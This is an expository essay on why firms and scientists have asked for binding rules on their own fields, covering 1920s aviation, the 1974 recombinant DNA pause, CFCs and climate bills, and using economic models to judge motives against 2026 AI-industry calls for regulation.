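# Firms and scientists who sought binding rules on their own field

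## The cases and the problem they share

Firms usually oppose new rules on their own business. Occasionally, though, a firm or a group of scientists asks a government, a funding agency or its rivals for rules that will restrain it along with everyone else in its field. US aviation firms made such requests in the 1920s and 1930s, molecular biologists made one in 1974, and chemical companies have made several since the 1980s.

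These requests are puzzling because the rules would burden those who ask for them. A regulated firm pays for tests, inspections and paperwork, and officials gain the power to fine it or stop its work. Managers who believe in greater care can take it without a law. A request for a rule therefore suggests that the firm wants its competitors to change, though it may want them to be safer or merely worse off.

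The AI industry has revived interest in the question. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that asks for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful AI models and for government power to block the release of models that fail. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft, so aviation history is already part of the argument about AI. In July, over 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. On 30 November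 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run Anthropic's rival OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

Critics have been quick to suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. When the June essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The older cases cannot show what Anthropic or OpenAI intends, but historians can see what the firms and scientists in those cases did after they got their rule, and can sometimes read what they wrote to one another beforehand.

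### The cases in brief

In the mid-1920s the leaders of the young US aviation industry urged Congress to regulate it. According to a history by the FAA, they believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. Congress responded with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating accidents, and setting up and running airways.

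Airlines went back to Congress in the 1930s to ask for federal control of competition as well as safety. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave a federal authority the power to decide which airlines could serve which routes and to supervise their fares.

The biologists addressed their request to other scientists. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter asking researchers to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, until an international conference could assess the hazards. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. Its recommendations went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the research, and the NIH issued guidelines in July 1976.

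DuPont was the world's dominant maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and that damage the ozone layer. After years of opposing limits on CFCs, it came to support international ones. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs, in 1987, and by 1988 DuPont supported a scheduled end to their manufacture. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's money in the air* that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the treaty, because regulation promised new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable.

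Other chemical companies adopted their own safety code in the 1980s. After the September 2001 attacks, their trade association asked Congress for security requirements that would also cover plants outside the code. In 2006 Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security to set them. Chemical makers later supported the 2016 overhaul of the main US law on chemical safety, which dated from 1976.

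### Why carelessness can pay

A small example shows how a firm could want a rule that binds it. Two firms, A and B, sell the same kind of product. Each chooses between careful and careless work. Care takes time and money, but an accident at either firm frightens the customers of both, so each firm does better when the other is careful. The numbers stand for profit.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
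|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from carelessness. If B is careless, A gets 1 from care and 2 from carelessness. So A gets one unit more by being careless, whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. Both end up careless with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

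Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest version of a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all were careful but each gains by being less careful than the rest. The firm that collects 4 while its rival is careful is a free rider, because it benefits from the other's restraint without showing any itself. Promises do not help much, because a firm that has promised to be careful still gains a unit by breaking its word.

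With a penalty of 2 for carelessness, a careless A gets 4 − 2 = 2 if B is careful, which is less than the 3 it would get from care. If B is careless, a careless A gets 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 it would get from care. Care is now more profitable whatever B does. Both firms choose it, both get 3, and neither pays the penalty. A firm that cared only about profit would have reason to ask for this rule, because the rule raises its profit from 2 to 3. The firm cannot get that increase alone, since its profit falls to 1 if it becomes careful and the other firm doesn't.

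The penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must also exceed the gain from carelessness, which is 1 in this example. A penalty of 2 therefore works only if inspectors catch more than half of offenders, and if they catch one in four, the penalty must exceed 4. Without an inspector, the payoffs are the same as in the original table.

Parts of the AI debate fit the example closely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues shared rules are needed so that cautious laboratories are not left behind. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". In the example's terms, it is describing the position in which a firm gets 1. But Constantin also notes that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what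 would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal will not change the incentives until someone adds a way to check compliance and a penalty for breaking the rules.

Amodei's September plan divides the work by who has to cooperate. Anthropic can give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and it committed to doing so without waiting for anyone. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress require the other companies in democratic countries, and sometimes their governments. Worldwide restraint also requires agreement with authoritarian states. The plan thus leaves the steps that would make a company fall furthest behind if it acted alone to collective action.

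The numbers in the example might be wrong, which is a serious objection to applying it too readily. If an accident hurts only the firm that has it, or if customers will pay extra for safety, care may be profitable without any rule. Amodei holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices help a company recruit, and competitors copy them to avoid losing staff. In the terms of the table, this raises the payoff from care. He still regards the commercial race to the bottom as very real, and the same essay outlines legislation, so he evidently does not expect recruitment alone to make companies careful enough.

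Unlike A and B, real firms also deal with each other repeatedly. Where there are few of them and each can see what the others are doing, fear of retaliation may keep them careful without a law. That becomes harder as the number of firms grows, and harder still when they work in secret. Real firms also differ from one another, and a rule that costs a large company little may ruin a small one. The large company then has a reason to ask for the rule that is unrelated to accidents.

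### Competition among scientists

Scientists compete for grants, patents and credit for being first, rather than for market share. If a laboratory stops to consider the hazards of an experiment, another may publish the result first.

Berg's own experience shows how this can happen. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would follow if DNA containing tumor genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he held off on his experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others moved quickly, and by the summer of 1973 had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Berg's caution had done little to slow the field, though it would be unfair to cast Cohen, Boyer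 and their colleagues as the careless firm in the table, because their experiment carried different risks from his.

The 1974 pause is also the best evidence that the table does not always hold. Breaking the pause carried no legal penalty and many scientists protested against it, yet everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine. One likely reason is that scientists get credit for being first by publishing. A biologist who broke the pause in secret could not have claimed that credit without revealing the violation, whereas a manufacturer that cuts corners can keep the savings without telling anyone.

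### The forms that restraint can take

People who ask for restraint may be asking for quite different things. The most important differences are in whom a measure binds and what happens to someone who breaks it.

| Form | Whom it binds | What a breach costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Firms or scientists that adopt it | Reputation, and sometimes membership of a trade body | White House accord on AI, 2026 |
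| Moratorium (an agreed temporary stop) | Those who agree to stop | The disapproval of colleagues | Pause on recombinant DNA work, 1974 |
| Funding condition | Researchers who take the funder's money | The grant | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
| Statute | Everyone in the country who does the regulated thing | A fine, a lost license or, under some laws, prison | Air Commerce Act, 1926 |
| Treaty | Governments that join, which then bind firms through national law | Trade restrictions or diplomatic pressure for the state; national penalties for the firm | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

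On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short White House accord on AI safety. Under the accord, companies should monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A binding rule in the stricter sense is backed by a penalty or some other loss. The accord has neither, so it belongs with the voluntary codes.

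A code of this kind can lead to a law or substitute for one. The accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations", but its supporters already disagree about whether these should follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. Two months later, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled, although the Democrats' coming control of Congress might change that.

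A funding condition binds only those who take the funder's money. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so the threat of losing a grant mattered to almost every American laboratory doing such work, but not to a company spending its own money. Statutes reach further but also have limits. According to the FAA, the first regulations under the Air Commerce Act, issued on 31 December 1926, required a license for every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and set a $500 fine for failing to apply. The requirement did not cover aircraft that did all their business inside one state.

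Firms sometimes turn to the government because agreeing among themselves could be legally risky. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court could see an agreement to slow down for safety in much the same way. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" for the AI industry and will need government support. Altman, however, said in remarks carried by ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, though he welcomed a federal framework.

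Restraint can also change form. The biologists began with a moratorium and ended with conditions on funding. Federal, state and local legislators also proposed statutes during the 1970s, but according to the National Library of Medicine, none became law.

### What the choice of cases leaves out

People remember these cases because someone asked for restraint and someone else later wrote about it. The cases don't include industries that fought every rule and won, trade associations whose requests failed in committee, or firms whose managers considered asking but decided against it.

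For that reason, we can't tell from the cases how often firms ask for rules or how often they get them. Suppose a hundred industries face a collective-action problem, and four of them ask for a binding rule and get one. The success rate is 40 percent if ten industries asked but less than 5 percent if ninety did, and a history of the four successes would read the same in both cases.

Some of the best-known accounts also come from interested parties. The history of the 1926 act cited here is the FAA's account of its own origins. The National Library of Medicine, which says the DNA guidelines were effective, is part of the NIH, which wrote them. Both probably have the dates and fines right, but their judgments about whether the rules worked need support from other sources.

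A well-documented case can show how a request for binding rules came about and what made it possible. Maxwell and Briscoe, for example, trace part of DuPont's role to differences among CFC producers, some of which stood to gain more than others from the proposed limits. They believe such differences are common in industry, but DuPont's case alone cannot show how often those differences lead a firm to ask for regulation.

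## Why a competitor would ask to be bound, and how to tell the reasons apart

In the two-firm example, a firm asks for a rule because it cannot afford to be careful alone. Economists who studied regulation in the 1970s and 1980s mostly looked for less flattering reasons. A firm may want a rule to keep newcomers out or raise competitors' costs. It may also ask for a rule it dislikes because it expects something worse. The reason matters to legislators because it affects what the firm will try to put into the law and how long its support will last.

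### Rules that an industry acquires

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for suspicion in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments, unlike companies, can tax people and forbid them to open a business, so companies have good reason to want those powers used on their behalf. They may seek subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors, or measures against substitute products, as when butter producers want the government to suppress margarine.

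Stigler's best example is oil import quotas, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that they sought quotas instead because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that took up refining. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new companies.

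Voters put up with rules that favor a few companies because such a rule can give those companies a great deal while costing each customer too little to be worth investigating. The companies can also offer a political party money and votes. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organize more easily than large, scattered ones.

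Stigler tested the theory on limits that US states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation among states. His results on occupational licensing were much weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large or concentrated in cities, but over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

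The theory is now closely associated with regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers a regulator or rule for its own benefit, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in Stigler's article. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket criticizes the article's most famous line as an overstatement, and some of the article's own evidence supports that criticism. The smallest refiners got oil quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. An industry's biggest companies can ask for a rule and still see much of the benefit go to others through the political process.

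### Rules that cost rivals more

A rule can also help a firm without keeping competitors out of the market. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman analyzed a market with one large firm and many small competitors. If a new product standard raises every firm's costs, the small firms produce less and the market price rises. At its original output, the large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if the price rises by 8 and its average cost by 5, it earns 3 more on every unit.

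Whether the price rises that much depends on the customers. With straight-line supply and demand, and the large firm's output unchanged, the price increase is

c × s / (s + d)

where c is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, s is the output they would add if the price rose by 1, and d is the amount customers would cut their purchases if the price rose by 1. If c is 10, s is 4 and d is 1, the price rises by 8. If customers are more willing to go without, so that d is 4, the price rises by only 5. The large firm's cost has also risen by 5, and it gains nothing.

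A firm that sells below cost to drive out competitors loses money now for uncertain profits later, while raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business. Salop and Scheffman also found that an industry sheltered from new entrants can profit from a rule that burdens all its firms equally, if customers don't cut back much and the rule raises the cost of making an extra unit by more than it raises the average cost. So a firm may be telling the truth when it says a rule will cost it as much as its competitors, yet be sacrificing nothing. But their paper is theoretical and chiefly about antitrust law, so it cannot show how often firms use regulation this way.

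Bruce Yandle came to a similar idea through his work in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations and hoped to get rid of wasteful ones. To his surprise, some people in the affected industries were afraid he would succeed. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained their fear with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, which supplies a public reason for them. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they make money when the legal sellers have to shut.

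Yandle called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It can be applied too easily after the fact, since almost any popular rule makes money for somebody. To show that a bootlegger mattered, a historian would need evidence that a company lobbied for the rule and that the rule would have been different without that lobbying.

### Rules that put careful firms on equal terms

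Before the 1930s, American states that wanted to protect workers were in much the same position as the firms in the two-firm example. A state that taxed its employers to pay for unemployment insurance might lose them to a state that did not. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, describe how states repeatedly tried to solve this through model statutes and interstate agreements. These attempts failed, partly because states that hoped to attract investment, especially in the South, had little reason to join.

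Companies have also asked for equal terms. When Germany began to require catalytic converters in cars in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for emission rules across Europe (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023, *How foes become allies*). They already had to bear the cost and wanted their foreign competitors to bear it too.

A firm that wants only equal terms is hard to distinguish from one that wants to raise its rivals' costs and take their customers, because both want rules that impose costs on others. But the first should be content with a rule that burdens it as heavily as its rivals, while the second will usually seek a rule that is easier for itself to meet than for its rivals.

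### Backing a rule to avoid a worse one

Defensive support requires no liking for the rule at all. Call the existing situation S, the proposed rule R and a harsher rule H. Let V stand for the value of each to the firm, and p for the probability of H if the firm does not back R. The firm backs R if

V(R) > (1 − p)V(S) + pV(H)

The right-hand side is the value the firm can expect without the proposed rule. Suppose the existing situation is worth 100 to the firm, the proposed rule 85 and the harsher rule 40. The right-hand side is then 100 − 60p. If p is 0.1, it equals 94, which is more than 85, so the firm should oppose the rule. If p is 0.4, it equals 76, so the firm should support the rule. The firm is indifferent when p is 0.25 and should support the rule when p is higher.

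Only the political outlook differs between the two situations. Campaigners who demand H can therefore win industry support for R even if they never come close to getting H. But if an election then cuts p from 0.4 to 0.1, the firm has reason to turn against the rule it has just endorsed. The formula leaves out the effect of the firm's own statement on p. Endorsing a moderate rule may satisfy the public and make a harsher one less likely, or it may persuade legislators that the industry is ready to give in.

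In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Two large electric utilities that burned mostly coal, American Electric Power and Duke Energy, supported such a law. Vormedal and Meckling attribute this largely to fear of the alternatives. By 2007 many chief executives had concluded that federal limits were nearly inevitable, several states were setting up their own schemes, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it would regulate emissions itself if Congress did not act. The companies' support also depended on getting a generous share of the permits free. In the formula's terms, fear of regulators and state laws lowered the right-hand side, while free permits raised V(R).

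### Wanting a rule or settling for it

Hacker and Pierson warn against inferring what a firm wants from its public position. They call a position "induced" or "strategic" if it reflects the best the firm thinks it can get. A firm that takes such a position and gets what it asked for may still be weak, because the option it preferred was never available.

Hacker and Pierson developed this point in a debate over the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal old-age insurance and set up unemployment insurance through the states. Several prominent executives supported the act, and some scholars have concluded that business helped to shape it. Hacker and Pierson reply that the supporters were few and that many of them were making the best of a defeat. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who sat on the government's advisory council, estimated that about 5 percent of employers favored any such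 program. Employers made three visible attempts to change the bill, including one to exempt companies with their own pension plans, and all three failed.

The political scientist Peter Swenson argues the opposite. He thinks the executives who spoke up represented a larger group, and that the reformers designed the act to suit employers who would come to value it later. Hacker and Pierson find little direct evidence that the reformers reasoned this way. Edwin Witte, the act's chief architect, thought unemployment insurance could very probably pass Congress without a single employer's support.

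The argument has since moved to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans created in 1965. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, argued that scholars too often take the statements of historical interest groups at face value, though few people would do so with a lobbyist today. Chapin (2019) welcomed Swenson's finding that federal health programs had significant business backing and that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. For 1935, the employers' failed amendments and Folsom's low estimate favor Hacker and Pierson. The Medicare case is less settled, but Swenson's finding is still a useful warning that a trade association may overstate or understate its members' support for reform.

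### Evidence from climate rules

The 2009 climate bill gave researchers a chance to study many firms at once. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) begins with a model of two competitors whose costs rise by different amounts when a government regulates emissions. In the model, the market price rises by a third of the two firms' combined increase in unit cost, so a firm profits from regulation only if its costs rise by less than half as much as its rival's. If a rule adds 12 to the rival's unit cost and 3 to the firm's own, the price rises by 5 and the firm's margin grows by 2. If the rule adds 6 to the firm's cost instead of 3, the price rises by 6 and the firm gains nothing.

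To test the idea, Kennard assembled data on 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. She estimated how hard the bill would hit each firm's competitors by counting how many were in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity, or that had coal reserves. Firms whose competitors were more exposed were more likely to support the bill. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with an increase of around 70 percent in the probability of support, relative to the usual rate. The firm's own location made little difference, which fits the idea that relative costs matter more than absolute ones.

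Missing data reduced the study's samples to 2,722 firms for coal reserves and 531 for coal use. The findings are also correlations, as Kennard says, so some other difference between the firms could explain part of the pattern. Share prices provide a separate check. After the House passed the bill, manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority of firms did better. Investors apparently thought the bill would make some firms more profitable even as it hurt their industry.

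Vormedal and Meckling studied the positions that US utilities, oil companies and carmakers took on climate policy from the 1990s to 2020. Nearly all of them opposed it at first. Around 2005 some began to give what Vormedal and Meckling call strategic support, backing policy that did not fit their economic interests. After 2013 more of them gave sincere support, meaning that the policy did fit those interests. To tell the two apart, Vormedal and Meckling compared each firm's position with its assets and checked whether it took the same position everywhere. They class the support of Exelon, a utility that generated over 90 percent of its power from nuclear plants, as sincere. Exelon expected the 2009 climate bill to bring net gains equal to 36 percent of its operating income, and it left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at the Chamber's opposition to regulating greenhouse gases.

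Support counts as "sincere" here if the rule fits the firm's interests, whatever the motive. So a firm that backs a rule purely to hurt its competitors counts as sincere, while an executive who backs a costly rule out of conscience counts as strategic. This method can identify firms that will probably keep supporting a rule, but it cannot show whether they care about the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

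### Five tests of motive

Historians can look at when a firm asked for a rule, what the rule would cost it, how strict a rule it sought, what it did afterward and what its people wrote in private. The table lists what one would expect to find under each main motive.

| Evidence | The firm wants careful rivals | The firm wants to burden rivals | The firm fears a worse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | It asks before any law is likely | It asks once it can comply cheaply | It asks when a harsher rule looks likely |
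| Cost to the asker | Similar to rivals' cost | Well below rivals' cost | Below the cost of the harsher rule |
| Strictness of the rule sought | Strict enough to stop cheating, with inspections | Strict where rivals are weak | Mild, and preferably a substitute for harsher rules |
| Later conduct | It supports enforcement, even against itself | It seeks changes that preserve its lead | It backs away when the threat fades |
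| Internal records | Worry about accidents and undercutting | Estimates of market share | Forecasts of legislation |

Timing is often the easiest to establish. Medicare's opponents proposed a batch of alternative plans in January 1965, when they expected the program to pass, according to a newspaper report cited in Broockman's *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences* (2019). Such late conversions look defensive. However, a firm that would gain from a rule may keep quiet while the government opposes the rule, because it would lose goodwill and achieve nothing by speaking up. If it speaks up after the government changes, it looks just like a firm that has given in. Early requests can also mislead, if executives saw a threat coming before anyone else did.

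A rule's cost to the firm or scientist asking for it means little unless it is compared with the cost to competitors and the cost of the likely alternative. Even the firm may misjudge these costs. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, opposed a state requirement for renewable energy in 2004. It then discovered that the rule was much harder on its biggest competitors, whose natural gas plants were older and less efficient, and it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007. A historian who worked out the costs from later data might wonder why Xcel had fought a rule that was good for it, but Kennard's account suggests that its managers didn't know the rule would help them.

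Strictness is an unreliable sign of sincerity, because a strict rule can also help a firm against weaker competitors. A firm may even propose a strict rule that it knows cannot pass, in order to hold up one that can. Mild proposals are ambiguous too, since a mild rule may be all that a legislature will accept. A proposal's details can reveal more than its overall severity. In 1935 many business representatives praised the idea of social security before attacking the "details" of the bill and asking Congress to delay it or break it up. Witte took this as an attempt to kill most of the bill.

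A firm's later conduct can show that it says different things in different places. Some of the utilities and oil companies that endorsed cap-and-trade stayed in trade associations that worked against it. But support after a law has passed is poor evidence of what a firm wanted beforehand. Most employers opposed Social Security but came to like it after it passed. They redesigned their company pensions around it, and many then saved money when Congress raised the public benefits. Firms can also support more generous benefits in order to limit a program's growth. Business leaders supported amendments in 1939 that made Social Security benefits more generous, but Hacker and Pierson say their chief goal was to shrink a reserve fund that they feared would pay for further expansion.

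Internal records come closest to showing what people thought, especially if they did not expect outsiders to read them. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a private group of employers that government advisers from business were prepared to "support something which they themselves don't believe in". He added that he wouldn't want anyone to repeat his remarks. This is strong evidence of defensive support, but Lund was describing what he thought other people believed, and he was trying to persuade his audience to take a harder line. Private documents also have purposes and audiences, they survive unevenly, and a memo from one department may not reflect the view of the executives who made the decision.

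### Mixed motives and useful rules

A firm can have several of these motives at once, and none of them need be strong enough to act on alone. Suppose a safety law would cost a firm 8 to obey, save it 6 by preventing accidents at other companies that frighten its customers, and earn it 4 by burdening competitors. Neither benefit covers the cost, but together they come to 10, so the firm supports the law. It would have opposed the law if either benefit had been missing, so there is no point in asking whether it "really" wanted safety or an advantage. People within a firm can also support the same rule for different reasons. Engineers may argue for it because they fear an accident, while the finance department agrees because the firm has already paid for the equipment the rule would require.

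A selfish reason for supporting a rule doesn't make the rule bad. England's Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labor and working hours, was just as valuable to children even though it also helped the owners of steam mills. Vormedal and Meckling recount that large urban textile producers came to support it as they switched to steam power, because their smaller, water-driven competitors relied more on children and long hours.

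The firm's advantage may still harm the public. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) discusses the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory. Peltzman points to the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Such a rule may be good for health on balance, but large, established firms can bear its cost much more easily than small innovators. Legislators therefore have to weigh the added safety against higher prices and fewer competitors, and ask whether a cheaper form of proof would protect patients equally well.

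However, making a rule easier on the weaker firms can reduce support for it. In Kennard's model, help for the firm with higher costs, such as free permits, narrows the gap between it and its competitor. The competitor then has less to gain from regulation and lobbies less for it. In some cases the government adopts a weaker rule than it would have without the help, even though the rule has become cheaper for the industry to obey.

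## Aviation firms and the safety law of 1926

A safety rule can bring a firm customers if people are staying away out of fear and can't tell careful firms from careless ones. American aviation was in this position in 1922. TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* reported that year's figures from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade association, which put the number of civilian airplanes in the country at 1,200. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought old government airplanes for a few hundred dollars and sold rides wherever they could, had 122 accidents, which injured 100.

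If the companies flew half of the airplanes and gypsy fliers flew the other half, the companies had 2 accidents for every 100 aircraft and the gypsy fliers had about 20, for an average of 11. A passenger who knew only the average would have thought a company's airplane more than five times as dangerous as it was. If careless pilots couldn't get a license, passengers would know whom to trust. Some of the worst pilots would also go out of business, and newspapers would have fewer crashes to report. The established companies could gain customers both ways while changing little about how they flew.

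The companies' problem therefore differed a little from the one in the two-firm example, where each firm is tempted to be careless. According to the Chamber, they already had repair shops, inspections and experienced pilots, but were bearing the consequences of other people's accidents.

But the Chamber compiled these figures itself and used them to ask Congress for a law. Gypsy fliers had 91 percent of the accidents, but the figures do not show how many flights they made, so their risk per flight is unknown. Professional pilots could have terrible safety records too. Of the first 40 pilots the Post Office hired to fly the mail, only eight were alive eight years later, according to *Taking Off* (McMillan Johnson, 2011), a history of American aviation policy between the wars.

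### Flying without rules

In the early 1920s the federal government did not license pilots or inspect civilian aircraft. It had sold thousands of surplus military airplanes cheaply after the First World War, and many former military pilots toured the country in them. Pilots often navigated by road maps and railroad tracks, and few could fly on instruments in bad weather. Buyers sometimes discovered a flaw in a new design only after paying for it. By the mid-1920s many towns had banned flying circuses.

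The states had made few aviation rules so far, but airline executives wanted federal pre-emption partly to head off future ones. In 1921 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, warned that without a national law the states would pass "independent and generally conflicting legislation". An airline that crossed several states might then have to satisfy each state's rules.

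Aviation firms were also short of money. Passenger lines kept failing, and manufacturers considered an order for several airplanes large. Big investors arrived mainly after 1925, when the government began offering private companies contracts to carry the mail. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* lists the lack of liability insurance among the airlines' troubles. Insurers had their own reasons to want rules, and Travelers Insurance Company's *Airplanes and Safety* opened its chapter on pilots by discussing the importance of legal regulation.

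### Five years of asking

Aviation executives began writing to Herbert Hoover soon after he became Secretary of Commerce in March 1921. In June, C. F. Riddin, president of Aeromarine Airways, thanked him for his interest in "the Federal Regulation of Aerial Routes". More than fifty executives also petitioned President Harding for federal leadership. In July, Hoover invited manufacturers, engineers and aircraft insurers to Washington. In his notes for the meeting, he called for flying rules, inspections and pilot licenses, partly to stop aviation "getting into bad repute because of its development as a stunt".

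That December, Hoover told a congressman that aviation was "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". Historians often repeat the remark, but Lee (1984) calls it hyperbole in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*. Hoover knew that other industries wanted regulation, and he was probably trying to enliven a speech the congressman was writing.

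The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, organized at the beginning of 1922, was the kind of trade association Hoover liked to work with. Lee describes how Hoover encouraged industries to solve their own problems through such associations, which would then help the government put the solutions into effect. Hoover corresponded regularly with the Chamber's general manager, Luther Bell. The industry's request was genuine, but it went to an official who already agreed with it and had helped the industry to organize.

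Congress was harder to persuade. Members of both parties introduced aviation bills in the early 1920s, but none passed. McMillan Johnson, drawing on the FAA historian Nick Komons, explains that the public wasn't demanding a law and the industry had too little influence to get one alone. Downs adds that manufacturers distrusted one another and that Hoover alienated some influential congressmen by mishandling the drafting of a bill.

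In February 1925 the Kelly Act allowed the Post Office to hire private companies to fly the mail. The act contained no safety rules, so pilots and airplanes that no federal official had examined would soon carry the mail. This made a safety law much more urgent.

President Coolidge became involved when General Billy Mitchell and his allies pushed for one department to run both military and civil aviation, and a House committee seemed likely to support them. Coolidge asked his college friend Dwight Morrow, a banker, to lead a board of inquiry. It heard 99 witnesses, about half of them fliers, and published its report two weeks before the House committee did, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. The Morrow Board recommended that military and civil aviation stay separate and that the federal government license pilots and inspect aircraft.

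The Senate passed a short bill in December 1925 and the House a much fuller one in April 1926. President Coolidge signed the compromise, the Air Commerce Act, on 20 May. The industry had demanded a law and supplied many of the ideas in it, but it got the law only when Coolidge needed an alternative to a plan he thought extreme and expensive.

### States' rights and the "aircraft trust"

The most divisive issue was whether federal rules should cover flights within a single state. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who wrote much of the House bill, wanted them to. Defenders of states' rights objected, and some governors and local officials wanted to license pilots themselves. House and Senate negotiators took advice from a subcommittee of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which argued that Congress could promote interstate flying without controlling local flights. The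 negotiators limited federal licensing to interstate and foreign commerce but made everyone on the airways obey federal traffic rules.

Downs criticizes the subcommittee for ignoring the danger of mixing regulated and unregulated aircraft. He also says the states never used the power they had kept, but that is hard to reconcile with what federal officials said at the time. In the autumn of 1930, TIME's *Aeronautics* reported that Clarence Young, by then the government's chief aviation regulator, was complaining about conflicting state and local laws. New Jersey, for instance, had banned seaplanes from landing on its inland lakes. Young wanted the states to give up all regulation of flying.

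Other opponents distrusted the people who would benefit. Poor aircraft production during the war had left many politicians suspicious of an "aviation trust", and Representative John Nelson of Wisconsin charged that an "aircraft trust" was behind Hoover's efforts. Some congressmen thought the House bill gave the Secretary of Commerce too much power. Others feared the cost of airports or argued that the bill took away landowners' rights to the air above their property.

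Hoover also answered people who thought private companies should pay for airways, as railroads had paid for their tracks. He replied that a railroad could keep competitors off its tracks, whereas any airline could navigate by another company's beacons without paying. Companies were therefore unlikely to build airways.

### What the Act required and what it gave

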